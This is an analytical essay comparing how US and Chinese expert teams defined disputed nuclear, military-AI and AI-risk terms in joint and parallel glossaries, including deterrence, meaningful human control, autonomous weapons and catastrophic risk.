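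The compilers could have given 威慑 two meanings, as they did for other terms that soldiers and diplomats use differently, but they may not have known that this was one of them. The textbook was classified, Kulacki wrote about it three years after the glossary came out, and none of the ten Chinese authors came from the missile force. The entry therefore settles the disagreement between the two teams but leaves out the one between two groups of Chinese specialists.

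A policy dispute recurs in the entry for "nuclear deterrence". The main definition covers preventing a nuclear attack by threatening nuclear retaliation, which both governments regard as a proper use of their weapons. A note adds that "in principle" a country could also use nuclear deterrence against conventional, chemical or biological attacks, and even against non-military assaults on its vital interests. China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first rules out these broader uses, while American policy in 2008 left the option open.

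"Extended nuclear deterrence", the protection of allies, has two definitions. In the first, a country threatens nuclear retaliation to prevent a nuclear attack on its allies. In the second, it makes the same threat to prevent a conventional attack on its allies or itself. For Japan, the difference is whether American nuclear weapons protect it only from nuclear attack or also from conventional invasion. The glossary presents both definitions fairly but attributes neither to a government, so newcomers have to work out for themselves that China says it will never make the second kind of threat.

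### Limited, minimum and maximum deterrence

In the entry for "limited deterrence," the compilers write that some scholars use the term and that "there is no consensus on the definition." No other entry between "absorbed dose" and "nuclear explosion" contains such an admission. They give two descriptions. In the first, limited deterrence requires enough ability to fight a nuclear war that a country can do serious damage to its enemy at every step of escalation and so deny it victory. In the second, the term refers to the French nuclear force.

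The first description was sensitive for the Chinese team. Alastair Iain Johnston, the political scientist among the American authors, had argued in the mid-1990s that Chinese military strategists were becoming interested in limited deterrence, and the glossary's wording is close to his. A country that only wants to retaliate against cities needs a modest number of missiles that can survive an attack. Limited deterrence, which means being able to respond at every step of escalation, also requires short-range weapons, accurate missiles and many more warheads. An American planner who thought China had chosen limited deterrence would therefore expect a larger and more varied Chinese arsenal.

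However, the entry does not mention China. The compilers attribute the term to "some scholars", and the only country they name is France. They usefully record the disagreement about what the term means but avoid the one about whether it describes China.

The glossary names China more readily in its entry for "maximum deterrence", a threat of massive nuclear attack backed by clear nuclear superiority. The definition attributes the term to "some Chinese military scholars" who used it "in the past." China was far from having nuclear superiority over the United States in 2008, so the idea embarrassed no one.

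The glossary gives "minimum deterrence" a single definition, taken from one source: threatening the lowest level of damage needed to prevent attack, with the fewest nuclear weapons possible. Again it names no country, though foreign analysts have often used the term for China's policy. Two people can accept the definition and still disagree about whether the fewest possible weapons means 20 or 500. The compilers were right not to try to settle that in a glossary, because the number depends on what would deter a particular enemy and on how many missiles would survive its attack.

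### No first use

A definition of "no-first-use of nuclear weapons" would have had to settle awkward questions, such as whether a country breaks the promise by launching its missiles on a radar warning, before any enemy warhead has landed, and whether it may respond with nuclear weapons if an enemy destroys its nuclear missiles with conventional ones. American experts have also asked whether the Chinese promise applies to territory China considers its own, meaning Taiwan. Chinese officials normally reply that it applies at all times and under all circumstances.

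The glossary translates "no first use" as 不首先使用核武器 (bù shǒuxiān shǐyòng héwǔqì) but does not define it. It also gives no definitions for "launch-on-warning", "launch-under-attack" or "nuclear blackmail" (核讹诈, hé'ézhà), a phrase Beijing has long used for American nuclear threats against China. Omitting the definitions avoids the disagreement over these terms.

The glossary explains China's no-first-use policy under its official Chinese name, "self-defensive nuclear strategy", so a reader who looks up only "no-first-use" will miss the explanation. This arrangement suited both teams because the Chinese could present the policy as their government described it, and the Americans could agree that this was what China called its policy without saying whether they believed it.

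### Stability and active defense

American and Soviet experts used "strategic stability" to mean a balance in which neither side could gain by striking first. They usually divided it into crisis stability, where neither side is tempted to strike first in a crisis, and arms race stability, where neither side feels pushed to build more weapons.

These ideas are harder to apply to the United States and China because the American arsenal was, and is, many times larger. Chinese experts have wanted to know whether Washington accepts that the United States will remain vulnerable to Chinese retaliation. American governments have avoided saying so, partly because this might worry Japan and partly because it would be unpopular at home.

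The glossary groups strategic stability with arms race stability, crisis stability and military stability. It translates the last three into Chinese but does not define them. It does define "crisis control" and "crisis management", which concern keeping a dispute from becoming a war. Each side could interpret the undefined terms to fit its own views. An American could argue that arms race stability requires China to stop building missiles, while a Chinese counterpart could argue that it requires the United States to stop building missile defenses.

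"Active defense" (积极防御, jījí fángyù) shows how well the compilers could handle a difficult term. It has three meanings, each in its own numbered note, with no general definition above them:

- In Chinese usage it describes the country's whole military strategy. China strikes only after the enemy has struck, uses military preparation and political struggle to prevent war, and, if war comes anyway, uses counterattacks and offensive operations for a defensive purpose.
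- In American usage it is a battlefield method, the use of limited attacks to keep an enemy out of a contested area.
- In discussions of missile defense it means shooting down missiles or their warheads, while "passive defense" means such things as blast shelters and stores of food.

An American officer who reads in a Chinese defense white paper that China follows a policy of active defense could easily take the term in its second or third meaning. The entry prevents this misreading because the compilers list the disputed meanings and identify who uses each one.

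The glossary leaves open the question of what Beijing would count as the enemy striking first. American analysts have long wondered about this, and in particular whether a declaration of independence by Taiwan would be enough. The note on Chinese strategy only repeats the Chinese formula, which is an official position that the Chinese authors had no authority to interpret.

### Five ways of handling a disagreement

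Across these entries the compilers dealt with disputed terms in five ways:

| What the compilers did | Terms | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Translated the term and left it undefined | no-first-use, crisis stability, nuclear blackmail, hegemonism | the other side's word, with no sign of a dispute |
| Listed several meanings without choosing | active defense, limited deterrence, extended nuclear deterrence | that the meanings differ, and sometimes whose they are |
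| Gave one country's account of its own policy | self-defensive nuclear strategy, dissuasion, new strategic triad | what that country says it is doing |
| Defined the word but not its disputed use | assassin's mace, hedging strategy | the ordinary meaning only |
| Left the term out | coercion, mutual vulnerability | nothing |

The subject index has no entry for "mutual vulnerability", the usual English name for what Chinese experts want the United States to accept. It also has none for "coercion", although Chinese and American experts regularly accuse each other's governments of it. An omission is the hardest of the five for a reader to notice, since readers rarely check a glossary for missing terms. "Assassin's mace" would also have been omitted if nobody had remembered Jiang's speech.

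The compilers numbered the definitions of a term but did not rank them, and each definition has its own source. Most dictionaries, by contrast, put the oldest or most common sense first. Leaving the definitions unranked probably saved the teams a good deal of argument, because neither had to accept that its meaning was secondary.

### Deliberate and accidental ambiguity

Some of the glossary's vagueness must be accidental rather than diplomatic, because 15 people wrote its roughly 1,000 entries largely by e-mail.

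There is good evidence that the glossary lists multiple meanings for some terms deliberately. In the preface, Lu and Tian say they want readers to be aware that a disputed term, used plainly, "may have alternative or ambiguous meanings." The entries for "active defense" and "limited deterrence" follow this policy. They are less ambiguous than they might look, because they show readers exactly where the uncertainty is.

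Deliberate ambiguity in the stricter sense is wording left open on purpose so that both sides can accept it. "Assassin's mace" is the clearest case, because Lu described the dispute and the printed definition avoids it. "Hedging strategy" is weaker evidence, because the compilers may have omitted China out of tact or just because they wanted a general definition of a general term.

The undefined terms are harder to judge. The preface presents them as the easy ones, which is believable for "half-life" but less so for "no-first-use", since several of the Chinese authors must have spent years answering foreigners' questions about it. They may have thought the Chinese term should be taken literally and needed no definition. Or both teams may have realized that any definition would start an argument they couldn't resolve. Nobody seems to have recorded the reason, and although leaving the term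 undefined was convenient, that doesn't prove it was deliberate.

Other ambiguities look like translation accidents. In the English entry, dissuasion means persuading other powers "to refrain from initiating a competition in military capabilities." In the Chinese text, the United States persuades other great powers to give up competing with it. The English does not specify whom the competition would be with, and it refers to a competition that has not yet begun. The policy therefore sounds blunter and more arrogant in Chinese. The translator may have been making the implied competitor explicit, and some critics of American policy would say the result is accurate. But the entry is marked as the source's own definition, and neither team had any reason to want the two columns to differ.

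A note in the same entry explains that the French word *dissuasion* essentially means deterrence. Without the note, a Chinese strategist could read a French document on *dissuasion nucléaire* and conclude that France shared an American policy of discouraging rivals from building weapons.

### For and against

The practical argument for deliberate ambiguity is that it allowed the two teams to finish the glossary. They had three joint meetings, and disagreements over Taiwan could have taken up all of them. Short, vague definitions of disputed terms let the teams move on to terms such as "centrifuge." Most of the terms were undisputed, and interpreters needed them even if strategists disagreed about "thrown mace."

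Another argument is that the authors, who were physicists and scholars, had no authority to say what their governments would do in a war. If the Chinese authors had agreed to define "assassin's mace" as a plan to cripple American forces near Taiwan, readers would have treated the definition as an admission, and Beijing would have had to disown it. The Americans would have faced a similar problem if they had defined hedging as preparation for war with China. Either government might well have gone on to disown the whole glossary because of one such entry.

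Diplomats call this practice constructive ambiguity and often associate it with Henry Kissinger. Relations between the United States and China depend on a well-known example. In the 1979 communiqué that established diplomatic relations, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text uses 承认 (chéngrèn), which is closer to "recognizes". American officials told the Senate that the English word was the one that counted. The two governments opened embassies anyway, and neither has since got the other to accept its reading.

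That example also shows why the practice suits a glossary less well. The communiqué's negotiators knew about the two words and had reasons not to force the issue, and each government could go on using its own text. People who use a glossary were not at the meetings. They open it because they don't know what a word means to the other side, and they have no way of knowing that a vague entry is deliberate. A joint glossary makes this worse because it carries both organizations' names, so readers will assume that they agreed on everything in it. Lu and Tian write that the glossary should help in work "where unambiguous understanding is essential."

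The entries support both arguments to different degrees. The "active defense" entry avoids a quarrel without misleading anyone, because the compilers attributed each meaning to those who use it. The "limited deterrence" entry does nearly as well, though it leaves a country unnamed. The single definition of "deterrence" is riskier. An American who relies on it will understand the Chinese experts he meets at conferences but may misunderstand the officers in charge of China's missiles. The entry doesn't include a warning because the compilers did not know it needed one.

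The book's most important gap is that it leaves "no-first-use" undefined. This probably does less harm than one would expect, because anyone who negotiates with China about nuclear weapons already knows the term is disputed. Vague entries for less famous terms do more damage because readers have no other reason to suspect a problem.

Of the disputed terms, "assassin's mace" has the worst definition. The vague wording let the work continue but can be mistaken for agreement. A Chinese delegate could truthfully tell an American that experts from both countries had examined the term together and concluded that it meant a special skill. A Chinese reader who looks up the term to learn why it worries Americans will not find the answer there.

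A note attributing the strategic meaning to American writers might have solved this, but it would have been hard to agree on. The labeled notes under "active defense" and "dissuasion" describe each country's own usage. A note on "assassin's mace" would have described what Americans suspected China of planning, and the Chinese authors would have had to publish it in Beijing, through a press owned by the state nuclear company. The teams may have had to choose between the harmless definition and no entry. If so, they were probably right to print the definition, since the entry at least gives an interpreter the correct Chinese phrase, but anyone who wants the American meaning has to look it up elsewhere.

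## Two parallel glossaries for military AI

Experts from Brookings and CISS wrote separate texts on 26 terms about AI in weapons and military command, and released both on 30 August 2024. This format lets the American team publish what it means by a term like "assassin's mace" without asking the Chinese team to endorse it.

### From talks to a glossary

In the Brookings Institution webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Xiao Qian described how the dialogue began. After a session on AI at a Beijing conference in July 2019, Brookings suggested it to Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS. Fu and John Allen, the retired general who was then president of Brookings, led the first three rounds. According to the South China Morning Post, the topics included which targets and data should be off-limits to AI weapons.

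Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue while at Brookings, said in the webinar that the teams deliberately published nothing for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each side sent the other memos on how it understood a topic. He thought the most useful ones were about how AI systems fail. If each military believes the other doesn't understand these failures, it will expect its rival to rush unsafe weapons into service, and may rush its own. Reading the other side's memo makes that belief harder to hold.

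Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who heads the American team, said the participants noticed early on that they had no shared definitions of key AI terms, which limited how precisely they could understand each other. Dong Ting of CISS joined in September 2023 through a working group on terminology. She found that everyone wanted to manage the risks of AI, but the experts repeatedly faced the question of what those risks were. She said tension between the two countries sometimes made other subjects hard to discuss, but the teams could still talk about terms.

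The Chinese side seems to have initially wanted something closer to a joint glossary. In Tsinghua CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024), the Chinese team wrote of a "comprehensive AI terms and concepts manual" based on both countries' official documents. CISS had proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and the teams had reached a "joint interpretation" of 25. Xiao said the P5 glossary had encouraged them, because if five nuclear powers could agree on such sensitive definitions after ten years of difficult talks, China and the United States might manage a joint glossary too.

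The teams discussed their first six terms in Munich in February 2024. Brookings explained afterwards that they had compared the definitions their governments' agencies had already published, rather than looking for a "lowest common denominator" definition. The introduction to the American glossary explains that the glossaries are parallel because each side needed to know precisely what the other meant.

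Neither team seems to have explained how the planned manual became two texts. The sources they chose were probably the reason. The experts could compare a Pentagon directive with a Chinese paper for the United Nations, but they had no power to merge them. Each side had also become used to setting out its own view in the early memos. A 2024 article on the website of CNAS, a Washington think tank, mentions a more ambitious effort around 2020, in which other experts in Track II talks were working on mutual definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons.

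### The August 2024 texts

Both teams arranged their terms under the same five headings: weapons, intelligent or autonomous platforms (mostly drones), technologies such as machine learning, action and control, and the human-machine relationship. The Chinese team published its text in Chinese and English.

The Brookings Institution (2024) credits the definitions to "the U.S. experts involved" in the dialogue. It thanks a coordinator, three editors and a web designer by name, but does not name the experts. Tsinghua CISS lists 14 authors with their employers. Seven worked at CISS. Zhu Qichao and Xie Haibin were professors at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Xu Weidi and Zhang Ling were retired senior colonels who had taught or done research at the PLA's National Defense University. The other three were a specialist in military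 law and two scholars of international relations. The Chinese side's April 2024 report had ended its list of names by mentioning a few important members "who prefer not to be identified."

The Americans relied heavily on Defense Department documents. About 30 of the 42 notes under the original five headings cite them, including the department's dictionary of military terms, its AI strategies, and Directive 3000.09, which sets its rules on autonomy in weapons. Most of the other notes cite a federal standards agency, a congressional commission on AI, or research institutes.

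The Chinese sources are more mixed. The team used the PLA's official volume of military terms from 2011, a military encyclopedia, national standards for AI vocabulary, and a paper that China submitted to the United Nations in 2022. For "intelligent weapons," it compiled a definition from the views of Chinese scholars over 20 years. One likely reason is that China had published less about its policies on military AI. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed war games for the dialogue, said in the webinar that the United States had already published its policies, while the participants were "still waiting" for comparable public statements from China.

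The notes in Tsinghua CISS's *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024), the Chinese-language original, trace the definition of "controllability" partly to two position papers by China's foreign ministry. The English version omits those notes, so the definition looks like the team's own.

The American team presents its definitions as interim and says it drew on government publications "where possible and appropriate." The Chinese team also calls its findings interim but gives no general warning that the definitions are unofficial.

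The official sources the Americans used contradicted each other in places. Their definition of "unmanned systems", from the standards agency, excludes missiles, but the Pentagon's dictionary defines a guided missile as an unmanned vehicle. The team printed both definitions and pointed out the conflict in a note.

### Autonomous weapons and human control

These are the two teams' answers for six of the terms:

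| Term | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | selects and attacks targets after activation with no further action by an operator, even if an operator can override it | no definition; China's policy of banning "unacceptable" systems and regulating "acceptable" ones |
| Meaningful human control | informed decisions by trained operators who know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful | human confirmation at critical points, such as before a strike |
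| Chain of command | the succession of commanding officers | "command relationship", a line of authority that can change with the mission |
| Decision point | a place and time at which a commander expects to make a key decision | the commander's act of deciding, after receiving orders |
| Trustworthy AI | systems that fit society's values; no method yet for measuring users' trust | people-centered AI that always stays under human control |
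| Artificial intelligence | the ability of machines to do tasks that normally need human intelligence | theories, methods, technologies and systems that simulate and extend human intelligence |

The American definition of an autonomous weapon comes word for word from Directive 3000.09 and doesn't require the weapon to kill anyone. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which has defended ships since 1980, is an autonomous weapon when it is set to find and shoot down incoming missiles by itself while a sailor watches.

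Under the same heading, the Chinese team reprinted passages, including the misprint "Parities" for "Parties", from *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which China had submitted to a UN group of government experts. In these passages, China argues that autonomy in a reconnaissance drone raises no humanitarian concern, that general bans could damage countries' legitimate defenses, and that governments should classify autonomous weapons as unacceptable or acceptable.

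The features of an "unacceptable" weapon appear four entries earlier, under "weapons system":

- Lethality: it carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
- Full autonomy: no human intervenes or has control at any time during the mission.
- Irreversibility: nobody can stop it once it has started.
- Indiscriminate killing: it kills regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- Evolution: it learns by itself and expands its functions beyond what humans predicted.

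"Irreversibility" is a poor translation of the Chinese term 无法终止性 (wúfǎ zhōngzhǐ xìng), which means that no one can terminate the weapon's operation. China's paper at the UN uses "impossibility for termination". An English reader will more likely take "irreversibility" to mean permanent damage. The Chinese team uses "reversibility" in that sense in its next entry, on non-lethal weapons.

The team also writes that unacceptable weapons should "meet, but not be limited to" the five features. This could mean that other features might also make a weapon unacceptable, or that a weapon needs all five and perhaps more. The UN paper is clearer because in it China suggests a treaty against systems with "all of the five", but the glossary leaves that sentence out.

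For "meaningful human control", the Americans used a definition that Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote for CNAS in 2015. It requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to be sure the attack is lawful. Engineers must have designed and tested the weapon for effective control, and the operators must be properly trained.

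The Chinese team begins its entry on "meaningful human control" by noting that this is "not an official military term" but a concept from scholars' papers, and then gives its own understanding of it. It isn't an official Pentagon term either, and Directive 3000.09 instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the American team quotes under "trustworthy AI". The American team's only indication that its definition of meaningful human control is unofficial is a note citing a think tank.

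The Chinese remark is also odd because, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, Chinese diplomats have consistently told the UN expert group that autonomous weapons must stay under meaningful human control. The remark is consistent with that position only if "official military term" means a term in the PLA's own vocabulary, which is probably what a team with several PLA scholars meant.

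The two definitions of meaningful human control differ in when a human must act. Under the American definition, an operator who knew the area and the weapon well enough could meet all three conditions at launch and then leave the weapon to operate on its own. The Chinese team expects humans to confirm at critical points, such as when the weapon verifies a target and before it strikes. The Chinese-language version says humans must give the "final" confirmation, but the English version omits "final".

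The Chinese test is stricter about timing but easier to pass without thinking. An officer who approves a strike every few seconds because a screen recommends it has confirmed each one but has hardly made an informed decision. Sun Chenghao, one of the 14 Chinese authors, raises this problem in a reply published with Sisson's essay *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, which sets out a method for ranking the risks of military AI. He writes that in many systems with a human nominally in charge, the human's role shrinks to "formal approval or symbolic oversight".

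Some Chinese participants think the two governments are close in substance. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes an essay by Qi Haotian of Peking University, another of the 14, who compares Directive 3000.09 with China's calls to keep military AI under human control and finds them "not fundamentally at odds, in spirit". He is probably right about the spirit, but the directive binds the people who build American weapons, and senior officials must approve some of those weapons before development begins and again before soldiers get them. The Chinese documents he cites are position papers and initiatives that urge all countries to be prudent.

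### A weapon its operator can call off

Suppose an army buys a drone that circles over a battlefield for hours, recognizes tanks by their shape and heat, and attacks them without needing approval. An operator watches on a screen and can call off an attack at any point before the drone dives. The drone's software doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

In American terms, this drone is an autonomous weapon even though its operator can stop it. The Pentagon calls this type of autonomous weapon "operator-supervised". The drone could also be under meaningful human control if the operator knew enough to judge that launching it in that area was lawful.

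The drone has one, or at most two, of the five features on the Chinese list. It is certainly lethal. Whether it is fully autonomous is debatable, because nobody intervenes on an ordinary mission but somebody could. It is not irreversible, because the operator can call it off, and this alone takes it out of the class China wants to ban. It doesn't evolve, because its software is fixed, and it doesn't kill indiscriminately if it works as designed.

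It is harder to say whether the drone is "acceptable", because an acceptable weapon must always remain under human control, and the Chinese glossary has two entries on that. The drone meets the definition of "controllability", which the team says is also known as "human control", because people can direct, supervise, suspend and terminate it. It doesn't meet the definition of "meaningful human control", which requires a human to confirm before each strike. An American could therefore call the drone an autonomous weapon under meaningful human control, while a Chinese counterpart could say that it isn't an unacceptable autonomous weapon but that nobody has meaningful control of it.

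In the original Chinese text, an acceptable weapon is one that humans can suspend (中止) at any time, and an unacceptable weapon is one that nobody can terminate (终止). Both verbs are pronounced *zhōngzhǐ*, so a listener can't tell them apart. The difference would matter for a drone that its operator can destroy in flight but not pause, which would be neither unacceptable nor, strictly, acceptable.

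The American entry for "chain of decision" lists six steps in its heading, including "task termination", but the team then defines four Pentagon terms for finding and checking targets, none of which is about stopping. The Chinese team does define task termination, and its reasons for ending a task include success, a lack of resources and circumstances beyond anyone's control. The definition doesn't mention a human stopping an attack after seeing that the target is, for example, a school bus.

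Under the Pentagon's definition, a ban on "autonomous weapons" would outlaw the drone and the Phalanx gun, as well as many missile defenses that have been in service for decades. No American government would accept such a ban. The United States and Russia oppose any new binding rules on these weapons, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

A Chinese expert who follows the 2022 paper would take a ban to cover only weapons with all five features. Armies could keep the drone, and each country would decide how to regulate it. China could sign such a ban and give up almost nothing, since few commanders want a weapon that they can't stop and that kills without regard to the target. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online post, quotes a study that found the Chinese definition sets "an extremely high threshold" for legal regulation. Chinese delegates told the study's researchers that they did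 not think the definition was narrow. They expected weapons with no human oversight to exist soon, especially in advanced countries like the United States.

If an American official rejects a ban, a Chinese counterpart with the five features in mind may conclude that Washington wants lethal weapons that nobody can stop. An American may think Beijing is offering to give up its tank-hunting drones if a Chinese official supports one. Either official could find the mistake by reading both glossaries, though the relevant entry in the Chinese one is under "weapons system".

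Since then, governments have come closer to agreeing on what the weapon is. The UN expert group, which includes both countries, adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system." The drone fits this description because the test is what the system can do, regardless of whether an operator could call it off. The description is closer to the Pentagon's definition than to China's list.

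A United Nations transcript preserves some understandings of the text that the group's chairman recorded. Under them, whether the description covers the drone apparently depends on its orders: it doesn't if officers send the drone against a particular formation that they have identified, but it does if they send it after tanks in general and it chooses which ones to attack.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL:Talk!, Aurel Sari thinks the consensus leaves important questions open. For example, modern weapons often take their data from a changing network of sensors, and the new wording doesn't settle which of those sensors belong to the weapon. A radar might count as part of a weapon simply because it could feed data to it.

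The governments also have yet to agree on what to prohibit. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that states at a review conference in November 2026 dropped the words "prohibitions and restrictions" from the final text and agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". China's negotiators can therefore still use its division between unacceptable and acceptable weapons, now to divide a category that everyone has accepted.

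### Terms without an equivalent

The Chinese team says twice that Chinese has no exact equivalent for an English military term. One of these terms is "chain of command", for which the nearest equivalent is 指挥关系 (zhǐhuī guānxì), "command relationship". The Pentagon defines the chain of command as a succession of officers from superior to subordinate. The Chinese team describes a continuous line of authority from the top down to the basic combat unit, and adds that commanders may replace one relationship with another when the operation or the organization of forces changes.

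This could matter in a treaty. In 2022 seven European countries proposed to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and "a responsible chain of command", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter on the UN talks. An American lawyer would ask which officers were responsible for the weapon, while a Chinese lawyer might ask which unit it was attached to that day. Both questions will usually lead to the same people, but perhaps not when a drone passes from one unit's control to another's in flight.

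"Decision point" is a larger mismatch. For the Pentagon, it is a point in space and time at which a commander or his staff expect to make a key decision, so planners can mark it on a map beforehand. The Chinese team offers 定下决心 (dìngxià juéxīn), literally "settling one's resolve", in which a commander receives an order, works out his superior's intent, judges the situation and decides what his troops will do. If the two governments agreed to keep a human at every decision point, an American planner might count a dozen in an operation, while a Chinese officer could think the commander met the requirement by making up his mind at the start.

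The Americans had the same difficulty with "intelligent weapons", a common phrase in Chinese military writing. The Pentagon has no settled term for such weapons, but they didn't point this out. Their entry instead defines intelligence in unmanned systems, as the ability to exercise "contextual autonomous capability".

The two glossaries define "swarm" differently. The American one defines it as a group of robots or uninhabited vehicles that coordinate their actions. The first definition in the Chinese one, taken from a national standard for AI terms, describes a group of AI processors or servers under unified control. The word 集群 (jíqún) can mean either a cluster of computers or a swarm of drones, and the Chinese team apparently took the official definition of the wrong one. The team also included a textbook passage on swarm intelligence, which is more relevant but doesn't mention weapons.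 If the two teams had written a joint glossary, an American would probably have questioned the definition about servers.

### Trustworthy AI, and AI itself

The American definition of "trustworthy AI" comes from the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for responsible AI, which acknowledges that defining trustworthiness in a testable way "remains a work in progress" and that nobody can yet measure users' trust. The Chinese entry lists aims for AI, which should increase human wellbeing, protect social security and personal privacy, and always remain under human control.

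The most useful difference between the glossaries is in how they define transparency. Both teams want people to be able to find out how an AI system works, but the Chinese team adds that transparency must not harm national interests or the interests of those with a stake in the system. Any government could easily accept this definition, because it could call a military system transparent while keeping its design secret. The American team doesn't state such a limit, although the Pentagon surely applies one.

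The definitions of AI itself differ less than they seem to. The Pentagon's 2018 strategy defines AI by what machines can do, such as recognizing patterns or making predictions. A 2018 Chinese white paper on technical standards includes both the field of study and its products, and describes systems that acquire knowledge and use it to get the best results. An old early-warning computer that recognizes a missile's path by fixed rules is arguably AI by the Pentagon's definition, but less clearly so by the Chinese one. That difference could matter if the two governments ever tried to list the uses of AI in their nuclear forces.

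The Chinese-language version has a second definition of AI that the English version lacks. It quotes the Tsinghua computer scientists Zhang Bo and Zhu Jun, who describe a third generation of AI that combines knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power. Early systems relied mostly on knowledge and later ones mostly on data. Zhang and Zhu think AI needs both to become 安全 (safe or secure), trustworthy and reliable. For an American trying to understand why some Chinese experts doubt that large language models are enough, this definition would be more helpful than the one the team translated.

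### One text or two

In a joint glossary, American experts could not have signed a definition of autonomous weapons that warned, on China's behalf, against general bans, and the Chinese authors would have had trouble endorsing a Pentagon directive. Writing separately also let each team say what its own government would want, which must have made the work safer for the Chinese authors who taught at military universities.

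It isn't clear that the parallel form saved time, even though the experts didn't have to agree. The AI working group existed by September 2023 and published 26 terms eleven months later, most of them with quoted definitions. The nuclear experts had agreed on about 1,000 terms in a year and a half. The comparison is a little unfair, because most of the nuclear terms needed only a translation and the AI experts had other business at their meetings, but 26 terms is still a modest result.

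Parallel glossaries have the advantage of exposing differences that joint drafting would have hidden. A joint entry on meaningful human control would probably have listed informed operators and confirmation before a strike together, obscuring the fact that a weapon can satisfy one side's test and fail the other's. Similarly, a Chinese team defining 威慑 (wēishè, "deterrence") alone might have mentioned coercion, which the nuclear glossary's joint definition leaves out.

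Dong thinks the real benefit is "understanding why we define things differently", according to China Daily. The participants may well have learned the reasons in Munich, but they didn't publish them. Neither glossary comments on the other, so readers have to guess. Each gives only one country's usage, though the Brookings page links to the Chinese texts. The China Daily article calls the result a "shared glossary", and readers who believe that have no reason to look for the second one.

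The two texts also lack agreed translations for interpreters, the most practical feature of the nuclear glossary. The American text contains no Chinese. The Chinese team translates "meaningful human control" as 有目的的人类控制 (yǒu mùdì de rénlèi kòngzhì), literally "purposeful human control", where many Chinese writers use 有意义的 (yǒu yìyì de), "meaningful". The difference matters because a drone that hunts tanks unwatched is still serving its operator's purpose. A joint team would have had to agree on which word to use.

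The nuclear experts had already combined the two forms in their entry for "active defense", which has separate Chinese and American notes under one agreed translation. The AI teams could do the same for the terms where they differ most, using the definitions they have published. Each side would have to accept the other's note as a fair description of the other's view, but would not have to agree with that view.

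For some terms, comparing the two glossaries would not be enough. In his reply to Sisson, Kahl proposes that the two countries develop "mutual definitions" of dangerous military actions involving AI, and distinguish intentional disruption of a system from accidental or unauthorized disruption. If an American drone crashed into a Chinese ship, officers in both capitals would need to know within minutes what the other side meant by "accidental".

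## Defining AI risk: catastrophe, control and loss of control

At their 12th round, in Munich on 13 and 14 February 2025, the experts in the Brookings–CISS dialogue moved from defining weapons terms to defining risk terms. They proposed 20 AI risk terms, and each team then defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS. The nine are catastrophic risk, existential risk, AI controllability, AI governability, intentional escalation, unintentional escalation, out-of-control AI-powered military crisis, strategic stability and dual-use technology. On 20 January 2026 both teams released definitions of a tenth term, loss of control (失控, shīkòng).

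The American glossary of 2024 was mostly quoted from the Pentagon. Risks were harder to define by quotation, since most of the events have never happened. The Brookings Institution credits a source for six of the ten American definitions. The American team seems to have written the other four itself: AI controllability, loss of control, out-of-control military crisis and strategic stability.

CISS published its nine definitions in a separate report. Chinese officials and other scholars also use most of these terms. They do not speak for the CISS team, but their usage gives some idea of how the American definitions will come across to readers in Beijing.

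### Catastrophic and existential risk

The American team defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a country's population or make at least 50% of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable at once, though not necessarily for good. It defines an existential risk by the same thresholds, applied to the whole world.

Few events in modern history reach the 20% threshold. The Khmer Rouge reached it by killing roughly a fifth to a quarter of Cambodia's people in the late 1970s. The Soviet Union lost about 14% of its people in the Second World War, which falls short of the threshold, at least if only deaths count. A fifth of the world's population is now more than 1.6 billion people.

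Brookings traces both thresholds to *How Much Is Enough?*, a book on American defense planning from 1961 to 1969 by Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith. Both men had worked in the Pentagon under Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who had to decide how many nuclear weapons the United States needed. McNamara judged that the United States could deter the Soviet Union if it could absorb a first strike and still destroy a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. He based these figures partly on an estimate of what Soviet leaders would find unbearable, and partly on the point beyond which extra warheads would destroy little more.

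The American team has therefore taken a measure of the damage the United States could do to an enemy and applied it to the damage AI might do to anyone. This makes some sense in a dialogue on national security, because the participants already think in terms of damage a state cannot accept. But nothing in McNamara's reasoning suggests that a disaster becomes different in kind at 20%.

The infrastructure threshold is also much easier to reach than McNamara's. He meant factories destroyed by bombs, while the glossary counts infrastructure that stops working temporarily. On 28 April 2025 nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours. Trains stopped, and phones and card payments failed in many places. Depending on how one counts, half of the two countries' infrastructure may have been "unusable", so a literal reader could call the blackout a catastrophe. On the same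 reading, a software fault that disabled half of the world's infrastructure for a day would be an existential event, even if nearly everyone survived.

People who write about AI risk normally use "catastrophe" to mean harm from which the world doesn't recover. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) describes an existential catastrophe as one that "permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential", for example by causing extinction. CeSIA, a French center for AI safety, uses a looser definition in its textbook, which includes mass deaths that leave the survivors unable to rebuild society to current standards. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study, distinguishes human extinction from global catastrophic risks, which it defines as events that seriously harm or set back civilization around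 the world.

The American glossary uses both words for smaller disasters than these writers do. It also leaves out some of the worst ones:

| Event | American glossary | Usual sense |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 15% of the people in every country and leaves the survivors healthy | neither catastrophic nor existential | global catastrophe |
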